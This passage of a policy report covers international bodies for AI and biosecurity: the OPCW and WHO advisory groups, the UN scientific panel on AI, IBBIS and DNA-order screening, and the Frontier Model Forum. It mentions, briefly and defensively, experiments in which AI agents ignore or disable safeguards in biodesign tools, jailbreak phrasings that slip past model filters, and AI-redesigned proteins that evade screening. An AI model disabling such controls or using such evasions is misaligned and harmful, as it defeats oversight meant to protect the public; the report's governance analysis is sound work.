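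It is too early to judge how much effect the report will have. The Director-General can start some of the work directly, but new staff and computer systems need money from a budget that states parties control. The board's earlier record is encouraging. According to *The Scientific Advisory Board* (2024), a short history of the board, a temporary group on education and outreach led to a permanent advisory board on that subject.

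### What carries over to biology

The two fields overlap on toxins. Ricin, for example, is a toxic chemical that comes from a plant, so both treaties cover it. The board has had working groups on the convergence of chemistry and biology and on the analysis of biological toxins. The second group is listed on a board agenda reprinted by OPCW (2023).

Some of the AI group's findings also apply to biology. The group paid close attention to cloud laboratories, where customers send instructions over the internet and robots carry out the experiments. It cited a RAND paper that identified 15 organisations offering such services. Biotechnology firms are among the usual customers. Someone with a biodesign tool but no laboratory could in principle have designs tested this way, so the operator is well placed to check who the customer is and what the work is for, much as a DNA synthesis company is.

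The institutional lessons are harder to transfer to biology. The OPCW can use recommendations about inspectors and declarations because it has staff to carry them out. The Biological Weapons Convention has only a small secretariat, so a similar report on biology would mostly have to ask governments to act, and specific recommendations would be harder to make without seeming to give orders to states.

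### WHO's advisory group

In September 2022 WHO issued a framework to help countries manage dangers from the life sciences. It covers laboratory safety, laboratory security and the oversight of dual-use research, which is legitimate research that someone could also misuse to cause harm. To support this work, WHO set up a technical advisory group on dual-use research and responsible practice in the life sciences.

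WHO recruited the members through an open call publicised by the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies. WHO appointed 20 people for two years, taking account of expertise, region and gender. They serve in a personal capacity, but WHO can end an appointment at any time if its interests require it.

WHO's web page gives the jobs of 19 members. About half work for governments, public laboratories or other public bodies. They include a manager in the Canadian government, a commissioner in the Ugandan government and a scientist at Britain's defence laboratory. Most of the others are academics. The AIxBio Global Forum's public list, by contrast, includes few officials. WHO's members should know what a ministry can realistically do, although civil servants who serve as individuals may still hesitate to embarrass their employers.

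The group could advise on AI without a new mandate, because its remit includes technologies related to the life sciences and WHO names AI among the relevant disciplines. However, none of the group's four formal functions mentions AI, and none of the 19 listed posts is with an AI developer. WHO lists reports from five meetings between January 2024 and January 2025. *Building Trust Through Transparency in Biorisk Management* (Madad and Lentzos, 2024), written by two members, describes the group's purpose as helping to put the 2022 framework into practice.

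That work bears on AI indirectly, since someone still has to build and test an AI-designed organism in a laboratory. *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Forman, Stevance and Popovici, 2025) cites a 2021 index in which 183 of 195 countries had no national oversight of the most worrying dual-use research. WHO has turned its framework into a step-by-step online tool that gives a government or laboratory a risk score and suggested priorities. A country that used it to close gaps in laboratory oversight would be better protected against misuse of biodesign tools, even if WHO never issued guidance on AI.

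### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025 to assess the opportunities and risks of AI in annual reports, with shorter briefs when needed. According to the United Nations, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied during an open call that autumn. After considering government nominations and other factors, the Secretary-General recommended 40 of the applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them all in February 2026. The members, 19 women and 21 men, serve for three years. They elected Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the AIxBio Global Forum's statement, and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

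No more than two members of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI may have the same nationality. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists two members each from the United States, China and Germany, and one each from 34 other countries. Americans and Chinese together hold a tenth of the seats, although companies in their two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. This makes it hard to dismiss the panel as speaking for either country.

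The nationality limit does not restrict ties to industry. Some members come from the private sector, although a United Nations press release (2026) describes all of them as "independent of any government, company or institution". "Independent" here can mean only that members take no instructions, as each has promised, and not that they have no links to companies. The report lists members by country, not by employer, so it does not show which of them have a stake in the AI industry. The secretariat's donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy.

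The panel wrote its preliminary report in about three months and published it in July 2026. Only a few short passages cover biology. The panel notes that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has over three million users and has sped up work on drugs and vaccines. The panel's main statement on the danger, which appears in a list of gaps in the evidence, is that studies show AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and deploying engineered biological agents. The panel adds that the extent of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic, remain poorly understood.

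The second half of that statement is sound, but the first half is too strong. The passage cites no studies, and the trials so far support the first half for biology done on a computer but not for laboratory work.

The General Assembly also limited the panel to non-military matters, and the panel concluded that this excludes biological risks to the extent that they concern the military domain. It can therefore study terrorists' use of chatbots, but not a state's use of AI in a secret weapons programme, which is a central concern of the Biological Weapons Convention.

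The panel plans to publish a full report in 2027 and briefs on pressing subjects before then. Its open-ended list of example subjects includes child safety, the environment and financial markets, but not biology. The panel would probably need outside help with a brief on biology, because the UN names only AI-related fields when describing the members' expertise. It may form working groups and consult other experts informally, so it could recruit biologists much as the OPCW's board recruited AI specialists.

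### What happens when members disagree

Every member of the OPCW's AI group had to accept its findings. Forman and colleagues write that diverse, independent bodies that reach consensus generally have high credibility. A unanimous report is also harder for a government to challenge. However, a member with doubts has to either give way or delay the report, and readers never learn of those doubts.

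The UN panel used a looser rule. Its members affirm broad agreement with the report, but "no member is expected to endorse every single point". This probably helped the 40 members finish in three months, but readers cannot tell whether one member or 15 rejected a given sentence. The panel reports disagreements among scientists in general, for instance over how much AI will raise economic growth, but does not say where its own members differ. WHO's public description of its group gives no procedure for disagreement.

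Recording dissent openly, as UNIDIR's speakers favoured, would avoid both problems. Suppose 33 of the UN panel's members accepted the sentence about expertise and seven thought the laboratory evidence did not support it. If a short note gave the number who disagreed and their reason, a health minister could see how firm the finding was and which new experiment might settle the question.

Recording dissent also carries a risk, because a government that dislikes a finding can quote the minority and ignore everyone else. The risk is greater where governments nominate the experts, since a dissent may then be a political objection presented as a scientific one. Requiring dissenters to sign their reservations and cite evidence would not prevent this, but it would make weak objections easier to recognise. Recording dissent still seems worth the risk on a subject as unsettled as AI and biology.

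### Conflicts of interest

WHO has the strictest published rule on conflicts of interest, under which members must have no "real, potential or apparent" conflict. WHO staff assess a declaration from each candidate before appointment. They can ask for another before any meeting and exclude a member based on it. Another WHO panel, the *Technical Advisory Group on Behavioural Sciences for Better Health*, also publishes members' names and short biographies for public comment.

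The UN panel's members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict, but the UN does not mention a ban on holding such interests. The OPCW board also has a conflict-of-interest rule, as Poland's delegate told the biological negotiators, and its AI group openly drew members from industry.

These differences affect who can take part. Under a strict reading of WHO's rule, an employee of an AI developer could hardly advise on safeguards for AI models, because the conflict would be apparent even if the advice was honest. A disclosure rule allows such people to serve, but it protects readers only if they can see what members have disclosed. The UN requires members to make disclosures but does not say it will publish them. Including a one-line summary of each member's relevant interests in the annual report would fix most of this problem with little extra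 work.

### Advice without instructions

All three panels are advisory, but they differ in how close they may come to telling governments what to do. The UN panel is the most restricted, because its reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Its members have still come close to prescribing policy. They called AI agents "a step change that demands action" and wrote that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, but they made no recommendations on biology.

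The WHO and OPCW groups can make specific recommendations because each advises an organisation. WHO can turn its group's advice into guidance for countries, and the OPCW can change its own practices. The UN panel has the widest political backing of these groups but the weakest means of turning its advice into action. It presents its findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to all member states that has no power to regulate. The UN cannot revise or veto the findings, which protects them from political editing. However, no official has to respond to them, whereas the OPCW's Director-General must respond to the OPCW group's advice.

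Forman and colleagues point out that international advisers are seldom visible to the people who make national decisions, so the influence of all such bodies depends on diplomats taking the advice home. The OPCW has tried to address this with briefings called "Science for Diplomats". A biology panel would need something similar for health and science ministries, which control laboratory rules and research funding but may send nobody to a disarmament meeting.

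### Independence and inside knowledge

Critics can object that panels of individuals do not know enough about the newest AI systems. The best evidence for this comes from the UN panel's own members, who write that developers have private knowledge of their systems and design most of the safety tests, while government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The private sector produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. A panel that works from published research will often describe models that developers have already replaced.

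Appointing company scientists as individuals gives a panel members who understand how developers test their models, but these members usually have no right to reveal unpublished results. Inviting companies to speak, as the OPCW did in 2024, brings in more information without giving the companies a vote.

The usual reply is that distance from developers protects a panel's independence, and this argument has some merit. A body that relied on companies for its evidence might soften its criticism to keep the evidence coming, and governments without an AI industry would have reason to distrust it. The UN panel was able to write that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill", which company representatives might well have resisted.

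The panels' independence comes from rules on instructions, interests and appointments, which would work equally well if members could see unpublished tests. Financial auditors, for example, examine a company's private records without joining its board. Similarly, a few members of a biology panel or a trusted evaluator could inspect confidential test results and report only whether they supported the developer's conclusion. This would also limit information hazards. None of the three panels has a published power to demand such access, so developers would have to grant it voluntarily or governments would have to require it.

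A panel's lack of access to unreleased models matters more for some questions than for others. A panel can judge from public evidence whether countries should oversee dual-use research, or whether customers of cloud laboratories should have to identify themselves. Governments also need people who can test models before release, because a panel cannot tell from public evidence whether a forthcoming model will give a novice dangerous help.

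## IBBIS and the standards for screening DNA orders

NTI launched the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent foundation in Geneva, in February 2024. IBBIS does some of the work of turning reports into rules or tools, which expert panels leave to others. It gives away software for checking DNA orders, hosts a group that writes technical standards, and maps DNA suppliers and the rules they work under.

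When a DNA company's screening finds that an order resembles a known pathogen or toxin, the company checks the customer and the intended use, then fills the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities. Screening matters for AI because an AI-designed virus exists only as a computer file until somebody makes its DNA.

### Who does the work

IBBIS is a foundation under Swiss law, so it has no members or shareholders, and its board legally controls it. An advisory group supports the board. The executive director, Piers Millett, was once deputy head of the Biological Weapons Convention's small secretariat, according to NTI's *International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS)*.

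Specialists do the technical work in separate groups. One of these, the Technical Consortium, is older than IBBIS. NTI and the World Economic Forum first convened it in May 2020 to help design a screening tool that any DNA company could use. Its experts came from industry, academia, government and civil society, as Yassif describes.

IBBIS also hosts the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC), which began in 2024 and works out which DNA sequences should prompt a closer look at the customer. In a 2026 funding appeal, SBRC reported more than 30 member organisations and 120 individuals. The organisations include DNA companies, all the major makers of screening software and the Frontier Model Forum, the association of AI developers. Members pay fees, but more than 40 scientific and governance experts advise without paying. SBRC has members in China and Latin America and wants more from outside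 Europe and North America.

### A free tool and a map of the gaps

IBBIS released its free, open-source screening software, the Common Mechanism, in May 2024. The software looks for sequences of concern, finds the regulated pathogens that a sequence most resembles, and identifies harmless genes that might otherwise cause false alarms (Wheeler, 2024, *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). IBBIS also offers resources for checking customers. Experts from Africa, Asia, Europe and North America helped develop the software, and IBBIS keeps it in Switzerland so that it does not appear to belong to any one country's system (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026, *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*).

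Free software removes one cost of screening, but a company still has to pay staff to investigate customers, and it may lose orders to competitors that don't screen. IBBIS's Global DNA Synthesis Map suggests that most suppliers have not taken on these costs. Of more than 700 known suppliers, only 69 have screening that outsiders can identify. More suppliers probably screen, since a company can do so without advertising it.

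In IBBIS's mapping of more than 60 countries, those with no policy on DNA synthesis usually have little screening. Researchers in 15 African countries told IBBIS that their suppliers did little or no screening. Zakaria and colleagues think this is usually because governments have never raised the subject, not because suppliers oppose screening. As a result, a supplier that does screen gets no recognition and has no clear place to report a suspicious order.

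A map like this would be safer to publish with totals for each country than with the status of each company, and the totals would still show governments where the gaps are. One goal of Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic fund that supports SBRC, is for public information to leave a malicious customer unsure which suppliers might let an order through (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

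### How a proposal becomes a standard

A company cannot tell from a list of controlled pathogens which orders to question, because most genes in even a dangerous bacterium have little to do with what makes it dangerous. Companies may lose legitimate customers if they are too cautious, or face penalties if they are permissive and a government later disagrees with their judgement. Beal and Alexanian (2025) argue in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* that this uncertainty gives companies a reason to oppose strict enforcement.

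SBRC tries to remove the uncertainty with a shared definition. It borrowed much of its procedure from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. Alexanian, Beal and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern*, describe the steps:

1. Any member can point out a gap in the definition, and the members discuss how to fill it.
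2. One or more members draft a formal proposal, with reasons, examples and citations to the scientific literature.
3. The members revise the draft until no significant technical concern remains unanswered, a state they call rough consensus.
4. The moderators give a week's notice for comments and then hold a poll, which lasts another week.
5. If the proposal passes, members revise the written rules and the collection of test sequences, and other members review the changes.

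A member who objects to a text in SBRC has to raise a technical problem, and the moderators judge whether the other members have answered it. This is faster than the Biological Weapons Convention talks, where a state can block a text simply by objecting, but it gives the moderators a good deal of power. In 2026 they were Rassin Lababidi of IBBIS, Tessa Alexanian, who had spent several years building the Common Mechanism, and Jacob Beal of RTX BBN, a company with its own screening program. Few people know the subject as well, but two of the three had a stake in particular tools. The poll and the required citations give other members some protection against a definition that suits those tools.

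To measure how often screening programs already agreed, Alexanian and colleagues ran about 1.1 million sequences through four of them, including the Common Mechanism and RTX BBN's. The programs gave a clear shared answer for 80.5% of the sequences and contradicted one another on 4.4%. For the rest, there was too little evidence to decide. SBRC's first set of rules reduced the disagreements by 44.3% for controlled viruses but by only 10.7% overall, which leaves nearly 4% of the sequences in dispute. The agreement is encouraging but does not prove that the shared answers are right, because all four programs can make the same mistake.

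SBRC labels disputed sequences as such instead of trying to settle every dispute before publishing. A regulator could therefore penalise a company for missing a sequence agreed to be dangerous, but not for its judgement on a disputed one. This seems a sensible way to make a standard enforceable while the science is incomplete.

Beal and Alexanian also argue that industry should lead. Companies and advisers have asked governments for guidance on specific sequences since 2006, but no government has built the necessary database. Security officials find it easier to call a sequence dangerous than to declare it safe, while companies have a strong incentive to identify safe sequences because they save money when they check fewer orders. That incentive is also the best argument against leaving the work to industry, since companies would help decide what needs checking. Beal and Alexanian answer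 that security officials would review the result, but this protects the public only if the officials have enough expertise to notice when a dangerous sequence has been left out.

IBBIS is also working on formal standards through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In 2024 ISO published the first globally negotiated standard with requirements for screening DNA orders, though no country has to adopt it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reports that another ISO standard on sequence screening is under consideration. SBRC thinks that a community of experts can move faster than ISO, and that speed matters because governments are writing their rules now.

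### The companies' own consortium

In 2009, long before IBBIS existed, DNA companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members agree to screen both orders and customers under a common protocol. American companies lead it, but large Chinese suppliers such as BGI and Tsingke Biotech also belong (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). China has no national screening policy, so these suppliers have agreed to screening that national policy does not require.

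| Body | Who belongs | What it produces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBBIS | No members; a board is in charge | Free software, a map of suppliers and work on standards | Cannot require anyone to screen |
| SBRC, hosted by IBBIS | DNA companies, software makers, AI developers and individual experts | A definition of sequences of concern, with test sets | Depends on volunteers' time and short-term funding |
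| IGSC | Mainly DNA companies | A common screening protocol | Members largely police themselves |

Jason Gammack, whose company belongs to this industry, calls the IGSC's arrangement useful but "largely an honor system" (*It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*). A study cited by Zakaria and colleagues supports that criticism. A fictitious organisation with no laboratory placed orders that should have raised suspicion, and 36 of 38 suppliers filled them. The 36 included 12 of the 13 IGSC members and 24 of the 25 other companies, so membership made almost no difference. However, the researchers had designed the orders to get past screening, so the result does not mean that members ignore obvious dangers.

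IBBIS and the IGSC work together more than they compete. SBRC grew out of an IGSC working group, and the IGSC is now one of its members. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's list of screening tools also labels the Common Mechanism's entry "IGSC Member". The IGSC's companies know what screening costs and how customers react to it, while IBBIS can bring in people who don't lose sales when checks become stricter.

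### Who may see the restricted data

In October 2025, *Science* published a study by Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues, who found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software sometimes failed to flag them. Major suppliers updated their software in response, but the full data could still have helped someone evade screening, so the researchers published their conclusions and placed the sensitive data and code under IBBIS's control.

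IBBIS sorts this material into tiers by how much harm it could do. A scientist who wants to see a restricted tier applies to IBBIS with their name, employer and purpose. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and IBBIS and the committee, not Microsoft or *Science*, decide whether to grant it. Successful applicants sign an agreement that limits what they may do with the material.

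This arrangement is better than the obvious alternatives. Full publication would have spread hazardous information, and complete secrecy would have prevented other scientists from checking the work. If Microsoft had kept control of access, a company that sells AI would have decided who could examine a study of AI's dangers.

IBBIS also has a stake in the access requests it decides, because it develops a screening tool and Alexanian co-wrote the study while on its staff. Reviewers from outside IBBIS should handle requests from rival toolmakers or from scientists who doubt the findings. IBBIS could also publish how many requests it approves and refuses in each region. This would reveal nothing dangerous and would show whether scientists at lesser-known institutions are treated fairly.

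SBRC also coordinates its members' response to newly discovered weaknesses in screening programs. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi explain the reason in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*. Unlike a typical software bug, a weakness in one program often exists in others too, so a company that announced a problem as soon as it had fixed its own product could leave everyone else's exposed.

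### From voluntary standards towards law

According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), private organisations developed screening software in the mid-2000s, before the US government first issued voluntary guidance in 2010. A 2024 framework told federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that declared they complied with it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the framework with one they could enforce.

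On 3 June 2026 AI company leaders, scientists and former officials published an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory that session. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the Nobel laureate David Baker, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. They also wanted suppliers to keep records of orders so that investigators could trace a threat that screening had missed. The full text, in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), calls the evidence on present-day AI risks "genuinely mixed" and also bases the case for screening on older concerns.

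The AI leaders gave up little by signing, because the duties they asked for would apply to DNA companies and not to their own models. Support from DNA companies is more significant, because they would have to comply. Twist Bioscience and Ginkgo have endorsed screening bills, though they also have a commercial reason to do so, since a law would impose the same costs on competitors that don't screen.

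Congress has not yet passed a law, but on 5 November 2026 the White House issued a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main requirements, which take full effect in October 2027:

- Anyone with federal life science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
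- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software that NIST has verified.
- They also have to check who their customers are, report any order that the software flags and store their records for a minimum of eight years.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that verified screening software has not authorised.
- Violators can lose their funding at once and become ineligible for more for up to five years.

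The policy replaces suppliers' own declarations with outside testing, which is a large improvement. Its main weakness is that privately funded laboratories and companies can still buy from any supplier. A future president could also revise it without congressional approval. Two bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could close these gaps, and NTI wants Congress to combine them into a law that covers every supplier.

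王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that scientists who spoke to *Science* welcomed the policy but had reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted whether NIST would have enough money for the work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the minimum length left room for evasion. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and that people can modify DNA without ordering it. She considers screening necessary but also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. Even Sentinel Bio, one of the main funders of screening, accepts that screening could become less reliable than its supporters had hoped.

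### How much of this was IBBIS's doing?

The political push came mostly from the United States, where presidents and lawmakers from both parties issued the orders and wrote the bills. Two American think tanks, the Institute for Progress (IFP) and the Foundation for American Innovation, organised the June letter, which credits the IGSC's voluntary safeguards but does not mention IBBIS.

IBBIS contributed expertise that made the policy easier to enforce. Since August 2025 NIST has run monthly screening tests under research agreements with IBBIS, MITRE and SecureDNA. SBRC says it has briefed NIST and the White House science office, and that regulators are building its standards into their own. That last claim comes from a fundraising appeal, so it deserves some caution, but the agreements with NIST show that American officials use IBBIS's help.

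The two kinds of influence are hard to separate because so few people work in this field. According to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, fewer than 50 people worldwide work on it full-time. IFP published that strategy in the same month as the letter, together with Sentinel Bio, which also funds SBRC. Alexanian moved from IBBIS to Sentinel Bio on 5 November, the day the White House issued its policy. Some of the pressure that looks purely national therefore came from people who also support the international work.

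The new policy may also weaken IBBIS's position. NIST will maintain its own list of sequences of concern and its own method for identifying them. If NIST adopts SBRC's definition, a voluntary international standard will gain the backing of the largest market. If it writes a different definition, suppliers will probably follow NIST's, because the penalties are tied to it.

American rules can also affect suppliers abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, and that rules for the whole US market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. The November policy will reach fewer orders because it covers only federally funded buyers. The European Union's proposed Biotech Act may add to the pressure on suppliers. It would make screening compulsory, with fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue,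 and Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027.

### Reach without the United Nations

In 2024 NTI named IBBIS's lack of official ties to the UN as a possible limit on its reach. IBBIS does have contact with officials, though this does not oblige any government to respond. SBRC has briefed the European Commission, the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board and the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinates export controls. Mayra Ameneiros, a senior fellow at IBBIS, sits on a WHO advisory group on health security, according to the National Academies' *Biological Threats in the Age of Emerging Biotechnology* (2026).

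The limit matters most in countries that have no screening policy. American funding rules give a supplier a reason to screen if it sells to American universities, but not if all its customers are in its own country. A health ministry that has never considered DNA synthesis is also more likely to act on advice from WHO, which its government helps to run, than from a private foundation. Zakaria and colleagues suggest that WHO or the OECD could help countries agree on basic requirements. One of them, Sophie Peresson, works for IBBIS, and is in effect acknowledging that it needs help with this.

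Moving the technical work into the UN would be a mistake, though, because definitions have to change quickly as AI tools improve, and SBRC can put a finished proposal to its members in two weeks. IBBIS would do better to keep that work and let WHO persuade governments to use the results.

Money is a more immediate problem. SBRC said in its funding appeal that it could maintain its work only until the end of 2026. It asked for at least $162,500 to continue through 2027, and for $539,800 to have its standards ready by mid-2027, a few months before the American policy takes full effect.

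## Two bodies with one kind of member: AI developers and government institutes

Most of the bodies described so far mix officials, scientists and companies, or admit every country. Two others each draw their members from a single sector. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is an association of companies that build the most advanced AI models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects government institutes that test such models. Members of a single-sector body face many of the same problems, which should help them agree quickly and talk frankly. They may also share the same interests, which would leave none of them with a reason to object.

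### Who may join the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and these six are still its only members. The FMF's *Membership* page lists three conditions for joining. A company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones, at scale. It must have a record on safety, which includes publishing its guidelines for managing risk, supporting outside evaluations and running reviews that could delay or stop a release. It must also take part in and help fund the FMF's work for at least three years.

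These conditions exclude most makers of biodesign tools, which are often university laboratories, although one member, Google, makes the protein model AlphaFold. No Chinese company is a member, so the members' agreements do not bind the developer of a model like Kimi K3.

The companies also run the association. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists a board of six, one from each member. Judging by their titles, at least four work on policy or public affairs. When Anthropic (2023) and the other founders announced the FMF, they promised an advisory board to help guide its strategy, but the annual report does not mention one. The FMF's revenue in its 2025 financial year was $3 million, a very small sum for companies of this size. In the *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), its executive director told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that the FMF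 has a policy against lobbying.

### How the AI-Bio workstream consults outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) works on biology through its AI-Bio workstream, which holds "bi-monthly" meetings of experts from the member companies and elsewhere. They discuss threat models, evaluations, thresholds and safeguards, and the FMF turns the discussions into short papers called issue briefs. According to the FMF's *AI-Bio Workstream* page, the outside experts come from government, universities and industry, and their fields include virology, bioengineering and pandemic preparedness. Before publication, specialists review each text for information hazards and for "attention hazards", the danger that publicity alone will interest malicious people in an idea.

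The FMF's outside advisers have no vote on its board. Its briefs do not name them, so readers cannot check whether they included critics of the industry. NTI's report on managed access, by contrast, named its 30 participants. The FMF sometimes records that experts disagreed, but not how many took each side.

Outside scientists also receive money through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme that the FMF now manages. The four founding companies and several philanthropies paid for it. One grant supported SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions on practical laboratory problems, some with original photographs. Another went to Nemesys Insights for about 1,000 test prompts on bacterial threats. In December 2025 those prompts were still awaiting an information hazard review before publication. These grants are probably the FMF's most useful contribution to testing,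 because they produced tests that the companies did not write.

### Guidance on testing and reporting

The Frontier Model Forum published its first biology brief in December 2024. The brief classifies tests by method and by subject, and NTI's evaluation working group plans to build on this classification. The three methods are benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks), red-teaming (in which experts try to get harmful help from a model) and controlled studies that compare people with and without AI. The four subjects are general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge and the automation of laboratory or design work.

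The classification makes it easier to see what a company has not tested. A developer might, for example, report thorough tests of its model's scientific knowledge but have no test of whether the model can carry out work unaided. The FMF further divided hazardous knowledge into stages, from forming an idea to increasing the effects of an attack. It said it would next match particular threats to the tests to find the gaps.

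In March 2025 the FMF turned to what evaluators should publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends three levels of disclosure:

- The public should normally see the research question, the general method, the models tested, the main findings and the study's limitations.
- Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers, may also see detailed threat models and full methods.
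- Only those who need it to act, such as the developer or a security agency, should see a specific way to exploit a model. Others might learn of it once the developer has fixed the problem, or after a set period such as 12 months.

Many of the experts wanted evaluators to publish details of "model enhancements", the extra software or training used to get the best performance out of a model. There was no consensus, so the FMF reserved these details for trusted networks. Without them, an outsider can't judge how hard the evaluators tried. The FMF suggests that evaluators could at least publish the number of hours they spent, which would help a little without revealing the details.

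Some of the experts also suggested that a company should disclose more than usual when it claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability. If the claim is true, the results contain less that could help an attacker, and the public has more reason to want them checked.

### One threshold in six versions

A threshold is a level of capability at which a developer should test a model further or strengthen its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025) compared the safety frameworks of all six members and found that their thresholds were slight variations on one idea. The companies ask whether a model would significantly help people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or use a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them.

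| Company | Whom the model would help | What the company compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | People who are not experts | Other publicly available research and tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic scientific or technical background | Online resources from 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | People with few resources | No baseline in the quoted wording |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Other publicly available research and tools |
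| Microsoft | Low-skilled people at its highest risk level, and better-trained people at the lower levels | No baseline in the quoted wording |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 |

Suppose a new model gives a novice far more help than anything available in 2021, but no more than a rival's chatbot already on sale. Under these wordings, the model could cross OpenAI's threshold but stay below Amazon's. The FMF notes that a fixed year keeps the standard from weakening as other tools improve, but may become outdated. The fixed year seems better for biology because, unlike Reflection's comparison with Kimi K3, it does not let a rival's release set the standard.

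The six companies share a description of the danger, but they have not agreed on what counts as "significant" help, so there is no common point at which they would all act. The FMF acknowledges that developers must still use their own judgement, which makes it hard to compare one company's decision with another's. A model that crosses the threshold only needs more assessment or better safeguards, and its developer may still release it.

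### Agents that use biodesign tools

The Frontier Model Forum's later briefs deal more with safeguards. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) classifies the ways to prevent misuse of a model and stresses that society also needs protective measures outside the model. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) covers what happens when a language-model agent operates biodesign tools on a user's behalf.

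This brief raises a problem for the managed access that NTI has proposed. Even if a toolmaker restricts its model to approved users, an agent might be able to approximate the tool's functions from published papers and open-source software. It might also help someone restore abilities that the toolmaker had removed. Controls inside the tool may not help much, because recent experiments suggest that agents can ignore or disable them. The FMF therefore also recommends controls on the agent and the surrounding software, and monitoring whole sequences of actions, because each request may look harmless on its own.

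The FMF also concedes that "no single entity" can manage these risks alone, and it asks for cooperation with toolmakers, governments and researchers. The brief relies on published studies and contains no new test results, although the FMF's members are the companies most likely to have such results.

### The agreement to share information

The companies exchange more among themselves than they publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page describes a voluntary agreement, signed by all six in March 2025, to share information about weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to steal or tamper with them, and "capabilities of concern", including those relevant to biological weapons. Jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, show the benefit most clearly. If a way of phrasing a virology question gets past one company's filters, it may well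 get past another's, and a warning lets every company fix the weakness.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security weaknesses, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to write guidance on how models should answer biological questions that have both legitimate and harmful uses, and to build test datasets. The FMF gave no figures, so readers cannot tell how often members share information. It planned to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers.

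Governments are not party to the agreement, so a health ministry may not hear about a dangerous capability even if six companies have told one another about it. Meserole said that many developers have separate voluntary arrangements with the US government, and asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows companies to share. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* distinguishes this kind of information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company informs an authority after something has gone wrong.

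### Companies writing their own guidance

Critics can reasonably say that the FMF lets companies set the standards others will judge them by. The members let each company interpret the word "significant" for itself. Nine of the 18 published evaluations listed with the 2024 classification came from members, so existing company practice heavily influenced what the FMF classified.

Coordination among leading AI firms also raises concerns about competition. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from antitrust law while lobbying for new regulation. Ferguson was responding to a proposal by Dario Amodei of Anthropic for a narrow exemption to coordinate on safety standards, not to the FMF, but the concern applies to any group of leading firms because rules that are easy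 for them to follow may be expensive for a smaller rival.

The companies' best reply is that nobody else can test their systems properly. Only they have the unfinished models, training data and records of what users ask. Guidance written without them could require tests that do not work or omit important ones.

This is a good reason to include the companies, but not to leave the decisions to them. Outsiders can run the tests if a developer gives them access. The British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024, and SecureBio also tests unreleased models. Deciding how much risk the public should bear also does not require special knowledge of a company's systems.

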